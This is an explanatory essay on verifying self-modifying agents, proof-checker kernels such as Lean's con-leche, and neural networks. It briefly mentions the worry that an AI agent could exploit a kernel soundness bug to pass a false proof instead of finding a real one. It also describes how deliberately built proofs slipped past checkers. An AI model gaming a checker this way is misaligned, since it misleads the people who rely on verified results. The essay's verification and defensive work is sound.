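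The full theorem gives conditions under which an agent keeps its way of making decisions. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs could meet those conditions as easily as a well-informed one, so even the full theorem would not guarantee that an agent's beliefs are true.

### Benchmarks instead of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) abandoned proof and built a system that measures the effect of each change it makes to itself. They argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For instance, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another.

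The system begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The language model and the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed.

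After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, which asks for changes to existing Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best SWE-bench agent also solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, so its improvements carried over to another benchmark. Two of the steps that led to that agent had lowered the score, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

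Test scores can mislead, however. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. Choosing the winner by its score on a small sample probably favoured some agents that were merely lucky. Benchmarks also miss any damage a rewrite does to properties they don't measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could worsen misalignment over successive generations. They ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change.

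Later systems have gone further in the same direction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents can also edit its own self-modification procedure, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not fully do.

### Proving that old behaviour survives

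A machine-checked proof is still possible if it has to establish less. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes letting a system modify itself in any way, provided each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker accepts. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, nobody has to trust the source of a change, which can be a person, a search program or a language model.

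Amin's main example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while running. In its notation the operation comes first, so (+ 1 2) means "add 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) has no meaning at first, because 2 is a number, not an operation.

Suppose that someone proposes a new rule: when a number stands in the place of an operation, multiply it by the numbers that follow. The gate, the part of the system that admits or rejects changes, demands a proof in Lean that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one. In Amin's example, this means that the new interpreter keeps the results the old one already gave. The proof considers two cases:

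- If an operation comes first, as in (+ 1 2), the new interpreter does what the old one did. The result is still 3.
- If a number comes first, as in (2 3 4), the old interpreter gave no result, so there is nothing to preserve. The new result is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

Lean accepts the proof and the gate admits the rule. Another proposal, which would double every numerical result, would change (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it. Each admitted change preserves the previous interpreter's behaviour, so any series of admitted changes preserves the original behaviour.

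Löb's theorem does not block this design, because the proofs are about the interpreter's results, not the soundness of Lean. The system can even change a gate's admission policy, but only through another gate one level up. Lean's checker does not change, and people trust it for reasons outside the system. Amin's design therefore has the kind of fixed part that the commenter on Demski's project had in mind.

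The guarantee covers only old behaviour. The gate would also admit a rule that made (2 3 4) equal 25, and it would block any change that corrected a wrong answer from the original interpreter. This policy would be too weak for a reasoner. Adding the rule of affirming the consequent to the riverside reasoner preserves every belief it already derives and adds new ones, some of which may be false.

Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker, more strictly requires a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. This excludes the bad rule, but also every sound rule that would let the system prove something new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that the new checker is sound. This could allow stronger rules, although their way of reasoning about truth inside HOL again requires assuming a large cardinal.

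## How much of a working reasoning engine has been proved correct?

Amin's gate admits a change whenever Lean accepts a proof about it, so an error in Lean's proof checker could let almost any change through. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme depends on a proof checker in the same way. Work on proving reasoning engines correct in advance has also gone furthest with proof checkers. They are small programs with explicit rules, and mathematicians agree that a checker fails if it accepts a proof of something false.

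Much of the code in a proof assistant such as Lean helps users find proofs, but only one small part, the kernel, determines whether a finished proof is valid. In Lean, every expression has a type, so 2 + 1 has the type "whole number". A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. To check a proof, the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. One statement, called False, should have no proofs. If anyone can get the kernel to accept an expression of type False, the kernel is unsound and will accept a proof of any statement.

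### Five layers

For a running checker to be reliable, five things have to be right:

1. The logic: no proof that follows the rules ends in a contradiction.
2. The checking algorithm: the method of applying the rules accepts only what they allow, even when it takes shortcuts such as reusing earlier answers.
3. The source code: the program text carries out the algorithm, even for enormous numbers and deeply nested expressions.
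4. The compiler and runtime: the compiler turns the source code into equivalent machine instructions, and the runtime, which handles memory and basic operations, works as intended.
5. The hardware: the processor and memory execute those instructions correctly.

Any layer that a proof does not cover stays in the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2023), Mario Carneiro named two theorems that would prove Lean's logic and kernel correct. One states that the rules of the logic have a model in set theory, and the other that everything the kernel accepts follows from those rules. He worried more about the program than the logic, because a big program leaves a lot of room for trivial errors.

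### Verified checkers before Lean

In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, his proof assistant for higher-order logic, to verify a detailed model of its own 400-line kernel. He wrote the model by hand and left out the rules for adding definitions. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, he could not expect HOL Light to prove its whole logic consistent, so he proved two related results. HOL Light proves its original logic consistent when given an extra axiom stating that a very large set exists. Without that axiom, it proves the consistency of a weaker logic that has no axiom of infinity.

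Milawa, the theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker, starts from a kernel of about 1,700 lines of Lisp. Jared Davis, who built it, and Magnus Myreen proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that the Lisp code follows it. They combined this with a proof about the machine code of the Lisp system that runs the kernel. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so they needed no new axiom, but anyone who relies on the result has to trust HOL4.

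Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson calls it the "ultimate" choice for people concerned mainly with soundness. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that compiled programs behave like their source code. The final theorem therefore covers Candle from its logic down to its machine code. It assumes that there is a universe of sets large enough to interpret higher-order logic and that the processor matches its formal description.

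Rocq, formerly called Coq, is an older proof assistant with a logic similar to Lean's. The MetaRocq project used Rocq to verify a type checker for most of Rocq's own language. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that the soundness proof depends on termination, meaning that evaluating an expression always ends. Rocq cannot prove this about its own logic, again because of Gödel, so the project assumes it. The same assumption would be false for Lean, which allows a kind of expression, found by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel, whose evaluation never ends. A consistency proof for Lean therefore cannot assume termination.

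### A model of Lean's logic

Carneiro had found such a route in his 2019 thesis. His model assigns a set to every type and an element to every expression. False statements get the empty set and true statements get a set with one element, so all proofs of the same statement count as the same object. He then shows that each rule preserves the property that an expression's element belongs to the set for its type. This is the riverside induction with "belongs to the set" in place of "is true". Since False gets the empty set, no expression can have type False.

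The model needs strong assumptions because every type itself has a type. The type of whole numbers belongs to a universe, that universe belongs to a larger one, and so on without end. In the model, each universe has to be a set that contains every type that can be formed from its members. Strongly inaccessible cardinals, which Fallenstein and Kumar also used, provide such sets. Any single proof uses finitely many universes, but there is no limit on how many, so the model assumes infinitely many of these cardinals, and the result is a relative consistency proof.

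Consistency alone would give little reason to believe what Lean proves about numbers, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about them. Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is an example. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, therefore prove that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Anyone who accepts that set theory should believe that there are infinitely many twin primes if they see a valid Lean proof of it.

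Carneiro's thesis also contained a mistake in an argument that sorted derivations into numbered levels. The argument required that putting a level-j expression inside a level-i one never gives a level above the larger of i and j, but the two levels add together. The argument supported the claim that each expression has essentially only one type, which Carneiro now lists as a conjecture. The consistency proof still holds because the model can be constructed in other ways that do not rely on that claim.

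The thesis describes Lean 3, and Lean 4 has a larger kernel. Both versions have inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A whole number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a whole number. Lean 4's kernel also directly handles nested inductive types, such as a family tree that consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Carneiro writes that this and another addition mean his original proof no longer applies directly, though later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

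### Proving the program

Carneiro wrote lean4lean, a second kernel for Lean, in Lean itself. It closely follows the official C++ kernel, so a proof about lean4lean is also evidence about the official kernel. Lean4lean can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel in his measurements.

The main body of lean4lean, which consists of functions that call one another, has been verified. One function works out an expression's type, another tests whether two expressions are equal by definition, and two more simplify expressions. The specification requires that if the equality test returns yes, the expressions are equal under the rules. The test may wrongly return no, since the worst result is that the kernel rejects a valid proof.

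These functions might call one another forever, because evaluation in Lean doesn't always terminate. Carneiro limits them to 1,000 nested calls, after which the kernel stops with an error. The limit is high enough for all of Mathlib, and it also makes it possible to prove correctness by induction on the depth of the calls.

The proof does not yet cover inductive types or the code that adds new definitions, and a kernel is useless without that code. The proof also relies on the conjecture that each expression has essentially one type.

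This work, though unfinished, exposed a soundness error in the official kernel. To save time, Lean stores a 20-bit number with each expression that records whether the expression contains certain variables. If the number became too large, the program printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no variables", so the kernel could treat an expression that contained a variable as if it had none. Carneiro discovered this when he failed to prove a theorem about the code and worked backwards to find out why, and the developers fixed it after he reported it. He observes that testing tends to miss such errors because they occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

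### The errors of 2026

For years, Lean users relied on several independent checkers, and people found very few soundness errors. People found more in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls a short spike of discoveries in the Lean kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Rocq already had a longer history of such errors, and its developers keep a public list of them.

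According to the Lean release notes (2026), the developers released fixes between 22 July and 21 August for eight errors that could make Lean accept a false statement, and for one more that possibly could. AI systems helped find all of them.

| Fix released | Soundness errors | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 28 July | 1 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance |
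| 10 August | 3, and 1 possible | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI specialised in cybersecurity |
| 21 August | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models |

The error fixed on 28 July attracted the most attention. Three days earlier, Kumar, who had worked with Fallenstein on reflection in HOL4, published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. This old conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

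The disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the official kernel left part of certain nested inductive types unchecked. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated error. In the disproof, the part that the official kernel left unchecked contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, which was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean error. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

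On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released the corrected version of Lean the same day.

Two checkers give strong protection against accidental mistakes in a proof if their errors are unrelated, because a mistaken proof would have to trigger an error in each checker to be accepted. Someone who knows about both errors can deliberately construct such a proof.

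The August errors were in different layers. One was in the checking algorithm. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal, and if it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal too. Because the equality test can miss valid matches, the kernel's result for A and C depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. This allowed a proof of False. Nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from this error. A second error let the kernel skip a safeguard when it could not tell whether an expression was a statement. Both the kernel and Nanoda accepted the false proof built from that error. The third was a memory error in the Lean runtime, which didn't affect checkers that run without that runtime.

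According to Lean's September release notes, exploiting these three errors requires deliberately constructed input. They are therefore a danger when someone checks a proof from an untrusted source, such as an AI, but not when mathematicians write Lean in the usual way. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel error to avoid finding a real proof. Breitner considers this a theoretical concern because he has not seen an agent try it without being asked.

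### A kernel with a consistency proof

Breitner concluded that the real remedy was a verified checker. During leave that began in July, his experiments with Lean led to con-leche, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche has come with Lean since October.

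"Consistent" here means that no environment (the collection of axioms, definitions and theorems that a checker has accepted) contains a proof of False. The theorem states that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which follows Carneiro's construction. False is the empty set in such a model, so it cannot have a proof. Because con-leche is itself a Lean program, the theorem applies to its source code and not to a handwritten model of the code like Harrison's.

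The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's logic can prove, the proof needs some assumption of this kind, because without one Lean would have proved its own consistency. The theorem covers only what con-leche accepts, so the evidence that it doesn't reject valid proofs comes from running it on real mathematics.

The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, even though people want con-leche partly as protection against errors in that kernel. This apparent circularity poses a limited risk, because the theorem could be false only if its proof had run into an error in the official kernel, and the errors of 2026 required unusual input. Other checkers can also examine the proof, and lean4lean accepts the con-leche development in about six minutes, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page.

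The verified kernel, con-leche, took 17.0 minutes in tests by the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel. On Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

Con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, which could contain errors. To reduce that risk, Breitner had an AI translate it into another language, Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to have exactly the same error, so a proof that passes both checkers is unlikely to have passed because of a compiler error.

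In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean users rushed to check it with con-leche, one of these checkers.

| Project | Layers with a proof | Main gaps above the hardware | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's HOL Light proof | logic and a model of the kernel | definitions, actual source code, compiler | a very large set, or a logic without the axiom of infinity |
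| Milawa | logic to machine code | none | HOL4 is sound |
| Candle | logic to machine code | none | a large enough universe of sets |
| MetaRocq | logic and checker, for most of the language | the rest of the language, compiler | evaluation always terminates |
| Carneiro's model | logic of Lean 3 | algorithm, source code, compiler | infinitely many inaccessible cardinals |
| lean4lean | main checking functions | inductive types, new definitions, compiler | unproved conjectures about types |
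| con-leche | logic to source code | compiler and runtime | a consistent set theory |
| con-ron | Rust code follows con-leche's algorithm | Rust compiler and runtime | con-leche's assumption, and that Aeneas is correct |

### Beneath the source code

Failures below the source code do happen. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified Lean implementation of zlib, a program for compressing data, by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

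*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a nonsensical few-line proof of that theorem that Lean marked as correct. The error came from a function that extracts part of a string, not from the kernel. The function's compiled version did not match its definition in the logic. Such a mismatch can affect proofs because Lean lets them rely on the results of running compiled code. Carneiro calls this feature "unsound by design", and Mathlib avoids it. The developers corrected the function in the next version of Lean.

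Arithmetic with very large numbers is another weak point, because the official kernel leaves it to an outside library called GMP. Old versions of GMP contained errors that could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. According to the Lean notes of 21 August, the developers had been building their portable Linux releases with one of those versions. They now require a newer version and limit the size of the numbers the kernel will handle.

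No project in the table covers the hardware. Repeating a check on a second machine guards against a temporary fault in one memory chip, but not against a design error in the type of processor both machines use. Even a perfect checker does not show that the statement it checked is the one its author meant. This is one reason Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests when an AI wrote the Lean code.

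### How much should a kernel do?

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, calls the July error "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The rules of the logic required a check that the program omitted. He also rejected a proposal to restrict metaprogramming, the feature that let people send such definitions straight to the kernel. An attacker has other ways to bypass the rest of Lean, so the kernel must reject bad definitions on its own.

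Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, blames the design of Lean's kernel, which he thinks does too much. Set theory and simple type theory, the logic behind HOL Light, start with a few basic principles from which users can construct inductive types. They describe the ways of building members as an operation on sets, take the smallest set closed under it, and prove that this set behaves as it should. Paulson compares the work to breaking rocks. But if someone makes a mistake in the construction, the proof fails, because the kernel has no special code for inductive types. Lean's kernel has such code, and a mistake in it can make false statements provable.

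The two positions are compatible. De Moura is right that the July error was in the program, but a kernel with more features gives its programmers more to get wrong. Lean's history supports Paulson on this point. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness error in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. The Lean 4 kernel added nested inductive types, fast arithmetic and other features, mainly for speed, and these additions introduced errors. De Moura's team is now working on simpler kernels. A small kernel can still contain errors, and Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness errors in Isabelle.

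Paulson also doubts that independent checkers are worth the large amount of memory needed to store a complete record of each proof. HOL Light and Isabelle don't need such a record, because their programming language lets only the kernel create theorems. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the errors Selsam had found by then. Although these errors weren't discovered with nanoda, running it alongside the official kernel would have protected users from them. This protection is incomplete, because both accepted the false proof in August.

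A consistency proof weakens Paulson's case for a small kernel, because a program's size matters less when a proof covers all of it, though size still affects how much work the proof takes. Whenever the developers change the kernel's rules, Breitner has to change con-leche and repair its proof.

### Where proof made a difference

Trying to prove checkers correct has exposed errors in checkers that people already used. Besides Carneiro's discovery in Lean, the MetaRocq team found an error in Rocq while working on the seemingly obvious property that an expression stays valid when one removes assumptions it does not mention.

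Lean4lean had the July error too, because Carneiro had copied its handling of inductive types from the official kernel and had not yet verified that part. De Moura says that completing the verification would have revealed the error. In November, lean4lean still gave wrong answers on 7 of the 150 tests in the Lean Kernel Arena that a checker should reject. Con-leche's theorem, by contrast, rules out the July error and every other mistake in con-leche's source code that could lead to a proof of False.

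Lean's good record before 2026 was weak evidence of its correctness, since stronger searchers found eight errors within about a month. A correct proof still holds when searchers improve, but it may lead them to look for errors in the parts it doesn't cover. One of the errors Selsam found in August was already outside the scope of con-leche's theorem, in the runtime that con-leche shares with the official kernel. Milawa and Candle have proofs that extend to machine code, which leaves less room for such attacks, but neither can check Lean proofs.

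Proofs also take less time to produce than they used to. Carneiro has worked on lean4lean for years and its verification is still unfinished, whereas con-leche went from an idea to part of Lean's standard distribution between July and October. The comparison somewhat favors con-leche, because Breitner and Claude could draw on Carneiro's model. The size of the proofs that need checking has also become a problem. A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic exceeds 13 million lines, and another development exceeds 50 million. De Moura says the present way of passing proofs to external checkers can't handle projects of that size.

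Con-leche's goal, never to accept a proof of False, is unusually simple and has an exact mathematical meaning. Nobody has proved anything comparable about Claude, which wrote con-leche, but this result doesn't require such a proof, because the official kernel checked Claude's work without relying on Claude's reasoning.

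## Can a learned component be proved sound?

Con-leche has a consistency proof because someone could go through the rules of Lean's logic one by one. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training instead of handwritten code, has no such list of rules. It is usually a neural network, which turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a constant. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, then replaces a negative total with 0. A training program gradually adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

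An induction could still go through a network layer by layer, since each layer follows from the previous one by exact arithmetic. But it couldn't show that each layer preserves truth, because a number inside a network, such as 0.37, is not a statement like the lines of the riverside derivation, and so is neither true nor false.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but no fixed rule leads from one sentence to the next, and the answer may not follow from the reasoning. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) had two such models complete code. They then selected the cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. In 22 percent of those cases for one model and 49 percent for the other, the final answer had more than a 10 percent chance of failing the same check.

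Researchers therefore prove a different kind of claim about a network, that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the claim might be that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

### Bounds by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units, and its output z is their sum:

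- a = ReLU(x − y)
- b = ReLU(y − x)
- z = a + b

Suppose the specification is that z never exceeds 1.5. Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it:

1. x and y lie between 0 and 1.
2. x − y lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, that is, between −1 and 1. So does y − x.
3. ReLU turns negative totals into 0, so a and b lie between 0 and 1.
4. z lies between 0 and 2.

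This is the riverside induction with "lies in its range" in place of "is true". The upper bound of 2 is correct, but it's too loose to prove the specification's limit of 1.5. z is the distance between x and y, which never exceeds 1. The method gives a looser bound because it treats a and b as independent, although they can't both be positive.

The error from interval arithmetic grows with depth. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, one layer computes s = x + y and d = x − y + 1, and the next computes s + d and s − d + 2. None of these values is negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The final values equal 2x + 1 and 2y + 1, so they lie between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic puts s and d between 0 and 2 and the final values between 0 and 4, a range twice as wide as the true one. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide.

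A better method tracks how each number depends on the inputs. For totals t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2. So a is at most (x − y + 1)/2 and b is at most (y − x + 1)/2. When we add these bounds, x and y cancel, which leaves z ≤ 1 and proves the specification. Such bounds are rarely exact in larger networks, but they are usually much tighter than interval bounds.

### Exact methods and the worst case

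An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is at least y, then b is 0 and z is x − y, which is at most 1. If x is less than y, then a is 0 and z is y − x, which is also at most 1. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which standard algorithms handle easily. But each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The best verifiers compute bounds first and split a case only if its bounds are too loose.

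In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates its specification. Running the network on such an input quickly confirms the violation. NP-completeness also means that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into this one.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it adds the unit ReLU(r − p − q), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output rules out fractions by adding up x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.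 The clauses can therefore all be true together exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

An algorithm that could verify every ReLU network in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and nobody has found one. But neither this result nor Rice's theorem shows that any particular network is hard to verify. The best evidence that many networks can be verified in practice comes from a yearly competition.

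### The 2026 competition

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how thirteen verifiers performed on comparable machines. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving that the condition holds or for finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

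The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the condition in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks, where "parameters" are the weights and constants.

| Network | Parameters | Condition | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | ten properties of the advice | 186 of 186 |
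| safeNLP, which sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | one class throughout a region of inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | same label when some or all pixels change | 18 of 18 |
| Two image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same label for slightly altered images | 160 of 200 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label when pixels change by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

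Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Four tools also solved all 100 problems made by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks.

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but they multiply computed values by one another, which makes tight bounds harder to find. The transformer benchmark also leaves out images that a simple method could handle, while some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel. The way a network is written matters too, since a program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

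Developers can instead train a network to be easier to verify, though this reduces its accuracy. One benchmark includes classifiers trained this way for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Of two networks tested for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the one with the higher provable accuracy labelled 84 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent would keep the correct label under every such change. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network's figures were 57 and 35 percent.

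### How reliable are the verifiers?

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark whose designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual searches miss.

Some errors may have gone unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner managed only 123. The organisers accept an answer of "holds" unless some tool produces a counterexample. Since none did, a program that answered "holds" every time would also have earned full marks. ACT may have been right, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

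Many verifiers also model a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computers that run the network round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, which can turn a pass into a violation when the output is close to the boundary of the specification.

A verifier is therefore part of the trusted base, as Lean's kernel was before con-leche. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every "holds" answer to come with a proof that a separate program could check. Until then, most of these results depend on large programs that nobody has verified.

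### Guarantees for language models

The competition's closest benchmark to language is safeNLP, which has two small classifiers. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other detects requests for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers took each sentence and several rewordings, drew a box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Proofs show that it does for 418 of the 1,080 boxes. In the other 662, the winner found a point that the classifier labels wrongly, though that point may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover the classifier's 4,000 parameters but not the language model that produces its input.

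Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a complete language model, GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. They let each of these numbers vary by up to 0.002 and asked whether the model's top choice for the next token could change. They certified that it could not for 45 of 50 texts when they compared it with only the other 19 leading candidates, and for 20 of 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

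This guarantee is very narrow. It covers one prompt and one next token, and the permitted variation is about 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified set contains no text other than the original. It is also not a strict proof, because one error term is estimated by sampling. The researchers doubled the largest error in their sample for safety, but the largest possible error may be greater still. They searched for counterexamples in 450 trials and found none.

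BEAVER instead bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a fixed check. It treats the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and it explores the most likely branches first. Suppose complete responses with a total probability of 0.55 have passed, others totaling 0.25 have failed, and the remaining 0.20 is unexplored. The chance of passing is then between 0.55 and 0.75, whatever the unexplored branches contain. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this chance is below 0.9, so they could already certify this one as risky. They prove that no other order of exploration reaches a given level of detail with fewer runs of the model.

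The evaluation covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and used 300 prompts for each of three checks: leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. On insecure code, the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was risky on 155 prompts and safe on 25, and the other 120 remained undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

These bounds don't rely on sampling, and they apply to models far larger than GPT-2. But each holds for a single prompt, for responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and only if the model picks tokens according to its unaltered probabilities. A "safe" prompt may still produce a bad response up to one time in ten. Longer responses multiply the branches, and Wadhwa and colleagues name this as the main barrier to scaling up. They extend the results to families of prompts by sampling the prompts, which gives a statistical guarantee.

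### Proofs that use an explanation

The methods so far treat a network as raw arithmetic. Someone who knew how the network worked might find a much shorter proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a network do what. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used its findings to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy.

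"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that pick out the largest number in a list. One possible proof is to run the network on every list. With 64 possible numbers, that takes 64⁴ runs, about 17 million, for lists of four, and about 10³⁶ runs for lists of twenty.

Now suppose someone discovers that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can then check, for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers, that the larger one always gets more attention, and limit how far the rest of the list can interfere. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The bound also tests the explanation,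 because a faithful explanation gives a better bound from less computation. If the explanation omits something important, the proof has to allow for the worst the omitted part could do, which weakens the bound.

Gross and colleagues got shorter proofs by using a fuller understanding of the model, though they call the evidence preliminary. The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". Real weights never match a tidy explanation exactly, and the remaining differences follow no pattern that a proof could use. The proof must therefore cover the case where they all push in the harmful direction at once, as interval arithmetic did with a and b, even though in practice they would mostly cancel out. As one remedy, they suggest estimating the typical effect instead of the worst one, but the result would no longer be a proof of the original claim.

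Their transformers had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued the work, but it is still far from covering a network that answers questions.

Explanations of larger networks may also be less dependable than they look. Earlier research identified two parts of GPT-2's first layer, called attention heads, that detect repeated words. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name, this time using bounds that don't rely on sampling. For variations of up to 0.0005, they could prove that one head's main focus stays on the same token in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. A proof that treated the two heads as interchangeable would probably fail.

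### Replacing the network with code

The alternative is to extract what the network has learned, write it as an ordinary program and discard the network. The two-unit network is an easy case. It computes the distance between x and y, so a single line of code, `abs(x - y)`, can replace it, and that line is easy to reason about.

A trained network's weights might be 0.98 and −1.03 where the formula needs 1 and −1, so the code would differ slightly from the network. That doesn't matter if the code is what runs, because the proof only has to show that the code meets the specification, not that it matches the network. Running the code avoids the problem of leftover errors, but only if the code captures the part of the network's behaviour that made it useful.

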